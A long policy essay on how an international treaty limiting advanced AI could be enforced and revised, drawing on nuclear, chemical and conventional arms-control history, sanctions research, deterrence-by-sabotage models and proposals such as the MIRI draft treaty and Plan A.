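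After the formal procedure failed, talks with the United States led North Korea to suspend its withdrawal in June 1993 and, under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, to freeze its plutonium programme for eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, and the IAEA referred the country to the Security Council again the next month.

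The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than thirteen years after the country refused the special inspection. China, which did not want its neighbour to collapse, had opposed sanctions until then. An attack was also unattractive, because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

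Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties were not enough to stop North Korea. Inspectors noticed the discrepancy within a year of arriving, but governments that had the evidence could not agree to act on it. Better verification of AI would not by itself solve that problem.

### Iran from the 2002 disclosures to the 2025 sanctions

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two undeclared Iranian nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. American and European restrictions on oil and banking later did much more economic damage.

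Under the deal that followed in 2015, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. By American estimates, its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with about 90% for weapons-grade uranium.

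The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had an unusual rule that stopped permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China could not prevent this, but they weakened the sanctions by calling the move invalid and refusing to recognise it.

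An AI treaty could make permission to run large data centres lapse unless the council renewed it. An accused member could then no longer protect itself by blocking a decision. But a party acting in bad faith could use such a rule to shut down a rival's lawful work.

### The strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, had put the delay at only a few months.

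The fate of the uranium is unknown. The IAEA had counted 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which its director general, Rafael Grossi, said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month. According to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), they had been unable to check it since the June bombing. The only Iranian facility they had inspected since then was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

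Inspectors were also due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began. They cancelled the visit, and seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Associated Press lists only military targets for these strikes, such as command posts, air defences and missile sites. But Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the war that began that day also hit nuclear facilities. Both reports can be true if the nuclear sites were hit later in the war. Without inspections, outsiders cannot tell how much further the war set the programme back.

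In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran's envoy said that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that nothing technical prevented the inspectors from returning. Grossi calls access a legal obligation. Iran has a point about the sequence, since the inspectors were working until the bombing began, but it must still account for the uranium despite the threats.

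The strikes therefore reduced what Iran could produce but made it much harder to find out what Iran already had. This trade-off would probably be worse for AI. Enriched uranium exists in one place at a time and takes years to replace, whereas a state can copy a trained model before an attack. If the attack drove out the inspectors, nobody would be left to look for the copies.

### Syria and the chemical weapons body

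In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Within weeks, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a deal between the United States and Russia. By the following summer, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The threat of force opened Syria to inspectors, unlike in Iran after 2025. The United States had offered not to attack if Syria disarmed, and Syria's ally Russia supported the demand.

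But the declaration was incomplete. A joint UN-OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that November. OPCW members got round the veto in June 2018 by voting to let the organisation's own staff identify who had used chemical weapons. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any party.

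Losing its vote at the OPCW in The Hague mattered little to a Syrian government fighting a civil war. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW then estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected with Syria's chemical weapons programme, whereas Assad's government had declared 27.

The Syrian case suggests that an AI treaty should let its members make findings by majority vote, as the OPCW did, and should take away something the violator values. Under the MIRI draft, that would be chips, since most parties have no vote on the council to lose.

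### Russia's biological weapons complaint

In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories did ordinary public health research, and the UN's disarmament office said it was not aware of any such programme. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could have checked. Russia called a formal meeting of the convention's parties, which ended in September without agreement.

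Russia then became the first state to use Article VI of the convention, which lets a party complain to the Security Council. It proposed a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained.

The evidence was weak and the complaint probably deserved to fail, but the United States could have vetoed even a strong one. A treaty that relies on the Security Council cannot enforce its rules against the United States or China, the two countries most able to break a limit on advanced AI. The episode also shows how a state can misuse a complaints procedure. Quick inspections would help clear innocent states as well as catch guilty ones.

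### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of how often sanctions work is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. They gave each of 174 cases since the First World War two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 34% of cases. They succeeded in about half of the cases where the aim was a modest change of policy, and in about 30% of those where it was to weaken a country's military.

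Robert Pape disputed an earlier version of the count, which listed 40 successes among 115 cases. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he accepted only five of the 40, or about 4% of all cases. He argued that force had settled 18 of the other 35, and that in most of the rest the target had made no real concession or the dispute was an ordinary trade quarrel. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that Pape credited sanctions only when they worked alone, although governments usually combine them with other pressure. Much of the gap between 34% and 4% therefore comes from different definitions of success.

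Both counts may miss the cases that matter most. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that since the late 1970s, the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Only countries with little to lose go ahead, and governments then punish them. Suppose 100 states are tempted to break a treaty, the threat of sanctions deters 80, and sanctions persuade 4 of the remaining 20 to stop. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20%, although sanctions or the threat of them had worked on 84 of the 100 states. In practice, it is hard to measure how many states a threat has deterred.

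Sanctions can also limit what a state can do even if they do not change its mind. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho judged that UN sanctions coerced targets into changing their behaviour in about 10% of episodes but effectively constrained them in a little over a quarter. Constraint may be the more realistic aim for AI, because a covert programme needs chips from a narrow supply chain. Smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China despite American controls, so sanctions on chips would slow a large programme but probably not stop it.

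Iran shows how much the terms of sanctions matter. Sanctions with wide international support and a clear offer to lift them helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal. After the United States left the deal in 2018, it applied heavy pressure with much less support, and Iran expanded its nuclear programme. Many other things changed between the two periods, including the governments on both sides. Still, a state that has seen a rival abandon one deal has less reason to expect relief from another.

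### Force against a state outside the treaty

The MIRI draft permits protective actions against non-parties, including states that have withdrawn. Scher and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. That reasoning explains why governments might use force but does not make it lawful.

The UN Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and under Article 103 it prevails over any conflicting treaty. A treaty cannot remove this protection from a country that never agreed to it. The parties can promise not to retaliate against each other for an attack on an outsider, as the draft requires, but that promise does not bind the outsider or its allies. The draft invokes the right of self-defence, but attacking a country that had only trained a model would stretch that right far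 beyond its usual limits.

The case for force is slightly stronger against a state that has left the treaty, because it accepted the withdrawal clause when it joined. States have tried before to give such consent in advance. In 1960 Cyprus accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey "take action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether "action" could include force. Even if such a clause did allow force, a departing state would say that it had withdrawn its consent when it left.

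Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the UN sanctions on North Korea, which applied even though the country had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and its resolution did not authorise force. They also cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025. The Non-Proliferation Treaty authorised neither, so these cases show only that states sometimes use force.

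The Security Council may act against a threat to peace before an attack has happened, so it could lawfully authorise force against any state except its five permanent members, which can veto its resolutions. If the United States and China both feared a third country's AI project, they might be able to persuade Russia, Britain and France to agree.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states rely on the threat of attack even without a treaty. It called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would try to stop the project before it succeeded, escalating from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. In theory, no state would start such a project, because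 each would expect its rivals to stop it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the difference in a formal model. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it doesn't and *I* the cost of striking. Attacking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

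If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, victory must be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of success (π), and 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. The ability to retaliate keeps π low, so both sides wait. In the model's AI race, the loser cannot retaliate against a state with superintelligence. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries suffer, so a state that holds back is not safe either.

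Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They argue that rivals would act before superintelligence existed, and compare this to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raise another objection. They argue that a state loses its project whether it obeys the treaty or rivals sabotage the project, so it might as well try. Let *V* be the value of success, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* any further harm from the attack. Ignoring the project's cost, a state gains by trying whenever (1 − *s*)*V* is greater than *sC*. If *C* is zero, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If *V* is 100 and sabotage works 80% of the time, *C* must exceed 25 to deter the state. Rivals then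 have to threaten damage beyond the AI project, which raises the risk of war.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, since developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the small, informal sample of exercises its author had seen, people playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other, and both sides kept going more slowly.

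Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful even if the rival continues. The rival has to spend money protecting its project, and if it ignores rising pressure, it reveals its intentions. The first point is fair, because the calculation above leaves out the cost of protection. But a threatened state might also protect its project simply out of fear.

### Knowing when to carry out the threat

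A threat works only if the rival knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interrupt it. They also think a red line can be somewhat vague, since American threats to respond to a devastating cyberattack seem to have worked without a precise threshold.

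MIRI objects that this red line comes dangerously late. Companies hand over research to AI gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to act. Drawing the line at the concentration of computing power or the making of advanced chips would be safer, because outsiders can observe these earlier. The MIRI draft takes a similar approach. An earlier line would mean losing some of the benefits of more advanced AI.

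It is also hard to see a rival's progress from outside. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack, or might miss a better algorithm and do nothing. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. By contrast, the Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* describes how aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive traces of a secret Soviet nuclear test within weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but poor visibility is also a reason to prefer a treaty that gives inspectors access.

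Supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will lead states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The historical evidence is mixed. A threat brought inspectors into Syria in 2013, but Iran cites continuing threats as its reason for keeping inspectors out.

The balance could also shift as states improve their defences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security must be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if projects were so well protected that rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

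### How much time strikes would buy

A 2026 model estimates how long physical attacks on computing would delay superintelligence in the United States or China. It assumes that the attacked country keeps building data centres as fast as it can and that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed. It also assumes that tighter controls on imported and smuggled chips will have cut China's share of the world's AI computing power from about 14% to 9% by the time of an attack.

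| What the attack does | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroys 50 to 90% of existing computing power once | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the lost ones |
| Disrupts the supply of new chips | Almost ten times the peak delay, but only if it happens early |
| Does both | A delay of similar size that remains achievable later |
| Does both, then keeps destroying 90% of new computing power each month | Much more effective, but requires an indefinite campaign |

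No version of the attack caused a delay of more than three years if it came in the last year before superintelligence. The overall estimate for physical attacks is a delay of one to five years. The attacked government could recover much of the lost time by giving 90% of the surviving chips to its leading developer. In some of the milder cases, that developer ended up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

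Even a single attack would involve several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country. This would also be much harder for China than for the United States, because China is less able to strike at a distance and the United States has more computing power to destroy. The threat is a poor basis for mutual deterrence if only one side can carry it out.

These results depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. The delay would be longer if investors stopped paying for data centres that an enemy was bombing, and shorter if algorithms improved faster than the model assumes. The model also leaves out cyberattacks and damage to anything except computing.

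The model also does not describe a country under a working treaty. Under such a treaty, inspectors would already be tracking new chips, so the violator could not replace its losses as easily and a strike might delay its programme for longer. But the attacker would have to know where the hidden chips were, and satellites and inspectors are likely to miss a small covert site.

Shutting down chips is a much less violent option when they are already under monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a monitored facility can cut the power to all its chips from a single point, and the MIRI draft requires a shutdown whenever inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. If the host government refused and expelled the inspectors, the other parties would know within hours that something was wrong, and they would still have a recent record of how many chips the country had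 and where.

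## Renegotiating the treaty

After stopping a covert programme, a treaty body may find that the limit the state broke was a poor one. It then has to decide whether to change the limit, and how to do so without rewarding that state.

### What the parties can change

Parties can adjust a treaty's thresholds and technical annexes, amend its main text, make side agreements or grant temporary waivers. Amending the main text is usually slowest, because under the Vienna Convention an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Scher and colleagues note that the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it and rely instead on a review conference every five years. States have never amended the Outer Space Treaty either, and negotiated new treaties when new problems arose in space.

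Article XIV of the MIRI draft makes amendment much easier, at least for the United States and China. As the executive council, they can change any article by consensus once they have sent the proposal and their reasons to all parties. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council may ignore them. All parties can attend a review conference every three years (Scher and colleagues think it may need to be more frequent), but the conference cannot amend the treaty. A country could therefore be bound by rules it never accepted, and its only remedy would be to leave on the draft's harsh terms.

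Thresholds can change faster. The draft's technical body proposes new figures, which either council member can veto. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general can immediately change the limits on training, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The wording lets the director-general raise limits as well as tighten them, though the power is presumably meant only for tightening. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 26 times the present ceiling, so negotiators should restrict the power to tightening limits.

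The technical body could also waive the ceiling for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. It would oversee any run above 10^24 FLOP, and either council member could veto the waiver.

Under the Vienna Convention, some of a treaty's parties can change its rules among themselves only if this does not harm the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. A side agreement between the United States and China to let each other train larger models would fail that test, because an uncontrollable system would endanger everyone.

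Plan A has no set procedure for settling disagreements about the capability ceiling that the two countries would raise together. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises this omission and quotes an example from the plan's scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American ones want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic doubts that either government would put its data centres at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle such disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that case-by-case bargaining with open research would still be better than the present situation.

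That may be true, but the missing procedure would also make breaches harder to judge. One of the best arguments against a state that cheats is that it could have asked for a change first, but this argument is weaker if the treaty gives the state no reliable way to ask.

### How slowly treaties change

The table below compares the speed of several procedures with the pace of AI progress. It assumes that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the rounded estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

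| Procedure | Time | Fall in the computation needed over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change in the MIRI draft | Immediate, for 30 days | 9% |
| Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Six months after parties receive notice of the decision | 1.7-fold |
| Adding Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists (2018 to 2020) | About 20 months from proposal to effect | 6-fold |
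| Review conferences in the MIRI draft | Every three years | 27-fold |
| Revising the flank limits on conventional forces in Europe (1993 to 1997) | More than four years from complaint to effect | About 100-fold |

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can quickly tighten its limits on chemicals it already controls, because a two-thirds majority can bind every party without a new ratification. The United States and China would probably not accept majority voting on AI. Consensus protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them, as Scher and colleagues point out. But if the council cannot agree to lower them, they become looser in effect as better algorithms let each permitted run produce a more capable model. Negotiators could schedule an annual cut in the thresholds that takes effect unless the council agrees to cancel it.

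Officials may also be slow to notice that a rule needs changing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method. Companies in Europe and the United States copy the method before American regulators make any progress with their Indian counterparts. Two months later, the regulators tell the president that the method may make models more deceptive. The commenter concluded that governments are better at controlling chips and factories than algorithms. The imagined delays are shorter than most of those in the table.

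### The flank limits of 1996

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped the number of tanks, artillery pieces, aircraft and other heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. It set tighter limits on ground weapons in the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's southern flank included the North Caucasus, where Russia went to war in Chechnya in December 1994.

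Russia complained from early 1993 that the flank limits no longer suited its security needs, according to the State Department report in the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997). It first asked the other parties to abolish or suspend the limits, then to exempt part of the North Caucasus. The United States and its allies rejected both requests, according to an American account published by the Acronym Institute. But NATO accepted that borders had changed since 1990 and that Russia's limit on armoured combat vehicles was low. When the limits took full effect in November 1995, Russia was still far above them and openly reported the weapons in the treaty's regular exchange of data.

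On 31 May 1996, the 30 parties agreed to remove several Russian regions and one Ukrainian region from the flank, so the old limits applied to a smaller area, and to give Russia three years to meet them. In return, Russia froze its forces across the original flank at 1,897 tanks, 4,397 armoured vehicles and 2,422 artillery pieces. It had to cut 97 tanks, 697 armoured vehicles and 22 artillery pieces by May 1999, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996).

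Russia's other concessions, set out in FAS's text of the *Final Document of the First Conference* (1996), included up to ten extra inspections a year, reports on its flank forces every six months and separate caps on armoured vehicles in four of the regions that had left the flank. One clause stopped states that had obeyed the limits from using the agreement to exceed them. The new map would take effect only after every party had approved it, which took until May 1997. Until then, the United States maintained that Russia was still in breach.

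Russia nevertheless gained from the agreement, which let it keep 3,700 armoured vehicles in an area where the original treaty had allowed it 1,380. Its neighbours bore most of the risk. Georgia said it still had "very serious concerns", and Turkey refused to enter any negotiation that would undermine the regional limits, according to Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference* (1997).

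Russia exceeded its flank limits again during the second Chechen war, which began in 1999. That November, the parties signed an adapted treaty that gave Russia still more room in the Caucasus in return for concessions to NATO, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. NATO members then refused to ratify it because Russia had not kept its promises to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had ratified it. In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty after 150 days, according to NTI. Russia withdrew from the original treaty in November 2023, and NATO members suspended it in response.

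The 1996 revision helped keep inspections and data exchanges going for another eleven years, although Russia continued to make demands. The treaty had already led to the removal of more than 58,000 weapons. For most of the 30 parties, continued inspections and data exchanges were probably worth the extra armoured vehicles, though Georgia had more reason to doubt it.

### The naval agreement of 1935

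The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited Germany to a small navy with no submarines. In March 1935 Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits, and in April Britain joined France and Italy in condemning this. Germany launched its first new submarine on 15 June. Three days later, Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany without France or Italy. The agreement let Germany build a fleet of up to 35% of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. Germany could also have up to 45% of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or match it if Germany decided this was necessary and discussed it with Britain first.

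Britain had better reasons for the agreement than its later reputation suggests. It hoped that capping the German fleet before it grew would prevent another race like the one before 1914 and keep enough British ships free to face Japan. British leaders also doubted that anyone could restore the Versailles limits without a war. The historian Joseph Maiolo has argued that the Admiralty wanted Germany to build a conventional fleet of battleships, because submarines and commerce raiders would threaten British trade more.

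Germany stayed within the overall cap for nearly four years, but its shipyards could hardly have built faster. It told Britain that its new battleships Bismarck and Tirpitz would displace 35,000 tons, when the true figure was more than 41,000. In December 1938 it claimed the right to as many submarines as Britain, and in April 1939 Hitler ended the agreement. Germany began the war that September with 57 submarines.

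The political damage came sooner. Britain signed the agreement even though France had objected. By accepting a fleet that Versailles forbade, Britain undermined the joint condemnation it had signed in April. It received no right of inspection in return, and Germany did not have to pause any construction.

### Whether revision rewards cheating

In both cases a state broke a rule and got a looser one. Other states might conclude that breaking a treaty is a quicker way to change it than asking.

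Suppose a treaty body judges a request for a higher limit in the same way whether or not the state has cheated. Cheating then gains the state only a head start, worth *E*. Inspectors find the programme with probability *d*, and if they do, the state faces a penalty *P*. Cheating is worthwhile if *E* is greater than *dP*. If inspectors find half of all covert programmes, the penalty must be at least twice the value of the head start to deter cheating. It must be larger if the treaty body is more generous to cheats than to honest applicants, perhaps because it wants a quick settlement.

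Four conditions help keep a state from gaining by cheating. Stopping or freezing the breach before renegotiating limits the head start it gave, and a new limit that applies to everyone prevents the violator from gaining a special privilege. Stronger verification raises *d*. The treaty body should grant only what it would have granted a compliant state.

| Condition | Flank limits, 1996 | Naval agreement, 1935 |
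|---|---|---|
| The breach stops or freezes first | Yes. Russia froze its forces and agreed to cuts | No. Germany kept building |
| The new limit applies to all | Partly. All 30 parties approved it, but only Russia and Ukraine gained room | No. The other Versailles powers had no say |
| Verification becomes stronger | Yes. Extra inspections and more frequent data | No. Britain gained no inspections |
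| The request would have been reasonable from a state that had complied | Largely. Ukraine had also asked for relief, and NATO rejected Russia's wider demands | Arguably. Many in Britain already thought the Versailles limits too harsh |

A freeze is harder to arrange for AI than for tanks. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a party that discovers a training run above the thresholds must report it and halt it until the technical body lets it resume. That would stop further training but not erase the head start. The treaty body could offset this by making the violator wait longer than the other parties to use the new limit. If the covert programme had put the state 18 months ahead, it would wait an extra 18 months.

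### The cost of refusing

Refusing every request from a violator can also damage a treaty, because the rule it broke may still be a bad one that needs changing. At the disarmament talks of 1932, Germany's last governments before Hitler demanded the same rights as other countries. In December Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted the demand in principle, but they had not agreed on new limits when Hitler came to power seven weeks later. He withdrew Germany from the talks in October 1933. An earlier concession might have strengthened moderate German politicians, or it might only have given Hitler a larger navy to start with.

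The end of the CFE Treaty is just as hard to interpret. When Russia suspended the original treaty, it cited NATO's refusal to ratify the adapted version, but Russia itself had failed to meet the conditions for ratification. It had other complaints, including NATO's expansion and American plans for missile defence.

Plan A is meant to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, without holding AI at a fixed level until then. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart, as arms control treaties have done before. A ceiling on AI capabilities that rises on an agreed schedule gives both governments a reason to stay in the deal.

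But higher limits can make a later collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under Plan A the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would run about 25 times faster than without the extra chips. In 2040 it would run about 600 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year could finish in less than a day.

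Plan A would make growth in computing power reversible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that each country should build its new data centres where its rival can destroy them if the deal fails. The United States might build in Mongolia, and China might build in Canada. Forethought doubts that leaders would destroy the data centres, because the economic loss would be immediate and certain. It prefers to limit computing power and let software improve slowly, partly because governments can add chips later more easily than they can destroy valuable ones. However, better software, unlike a data centre, can leak to covert projects.

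Loosening a limit is usually easier than tightening it again, so a treaty body that is unsure about a request to loosen one should start with a temporary waiver. It should decide whether the rule is wrong separately from what consequences the violator should face, so that a state can win its argument about the rule and still be held responsible for breaking it.

### A request to raise the ceiling for cyber defence

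The MIRI draft caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a party asks to use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that finds flaws in the software its hospitals and power companies use. The run would take about twelve days on 10,000 H100s.

The state's best argument comes from Scher and colleagues, who expect a period in which AI systems can attack critical infrastructure before other AI systems have secured it. But the treaty's other parties would be under the same ceiling, so the state should explain who is likely to have better tools than its own defenders. It might point to a country outside the treaty or to evidence of a covert programme.

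The state should then show that permitted work is not enough. The draft lets parties keep using existing models and, with approval, train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The state could adapt one of these to search for flaws, and should report how well that works before it asks for anything larger.

The state should next show that a larger training run would help. It could plant 1,000 known flaws in test software and try models of several sizes. If models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP found 50%, 60% and 70% of the flaws, a model trained with 10^25 might find about 80%. If they found 68%, 70% and 70%, more computation would probably achieve little. Such forecasts can be wrong. The state should also show that its hospitals and power companies can install repairs quickly, because finding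 more flaws is of little use to an organisation that takes months to fix known ones.

In return, the other parties could ask for a single supervised training run at a monitored facility, using approved methods. The technical body would test copies of the model during training and could order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. The waiver would have an end date, after which the state would need permission to keep using the model. Any party with similar evidence could apply on the same terms. The parties might also want to inspect the defence offices that used the model.

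The most valuable term would be a duty to report every flaw to the software's maintainers. In the earlier example, software has 100 serious flaws and each country's current tools find half of them, so a rival can exploit an average of 25. A waiver that lets the rival find 90% would raise that average to 45 and leave its neighbours worse off. But if the rival reports all 90 and everyone repairs them, only 10 remain. Another attacker with the old tools could then exploit an average of 2.5 flaws instead of 25, so the neighbours would be much safer.

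The requesting state might keep some of its discoveries secret. In this example, it would have to withhold more than about 56% of them before it could exploit more of its neighbours' flaws than it could without the waiver. Inspectors would not therefore need to catch every omission, although a few flaws in power grids could matter more than dozens elsewhere.

None of this reduces the risk that the state loses control of the model. A government that worries mainly about that risk could reasonably refuse, or insist on a smaller first step, such as 2 × 10^24 FLOP, with tests before anything larger. Raising the general ceiling would be worse for that government than granting a waiver, because every party could then train a model of that size for any purpose.

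The request is harder to judge if inspectors have caught the state with a secret model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The treaty body should apply the same tests and not count the model's existence in the state's favour. It could require the state to seal the secret model and, if the request succeeds, train a new one under supervision. Retraining on 10,000 H100s would delay the defensive work by only about twelve days, so a state that wanted the model for defence would have little reason to refuse.

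## Bringing the programme under oversight

A state that has stopped a covert AI programme still has its chips, its staff and perhaps a finished model, whether or not the parties change the limit. The treaty body has to find out what the programme did, decide which parts may continue, and keep checking them for years. Nuclear inspectors call these continuing checks safeguards.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) contrasts safeguards with arms control verification. Safeguards show that a country's civilian nuclear work stays civilian, while arms control verification lets rivals check each other's compliance with limits they have both accepted. An exposed AI programme needs both, because the cheated rival has to believe the inspectors' findings.

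No treaty sets out a procedure for AI, but nuclear practice suggests this order:

1. The state stops the forbidden work, and inspectors seal the chips, models and records. Nobody deletes anything yet.
2. The state declares every site, chip, training run, model and supplier connected with the programme, back to its beginning.
3. Inspectors reconstruct the programme's history from records, measurements and interviews, and compare it with the declaration.
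4. The treaty body decides what the state must dismantle, what it may convert to other uses and what it may continue.
5. Safeguards begin at everything that remains, with no end date.

A state that deletes its models and logs on the day it stops the programme destroys the evidence inspectors need to reconstruct what happened, even though the deletion may look cooperative.

### South Africa's uranium accounts

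South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh before its government stopped production in November 1989. Workers melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only that July, so the bombs had not breached it. According to a United Nations document, the treaty also did not require the government to disclose them. The country's first declaration, in October 1991, did not mention the weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, later explained that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

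The IAEA's members asked it to check that the declaration was complete. Its main tool was a balance of uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235 but does not create it, so what goes in should equal what comes out:

*F* × *x*(F) = *P* × *x*(P) + *W* × *x*(W)

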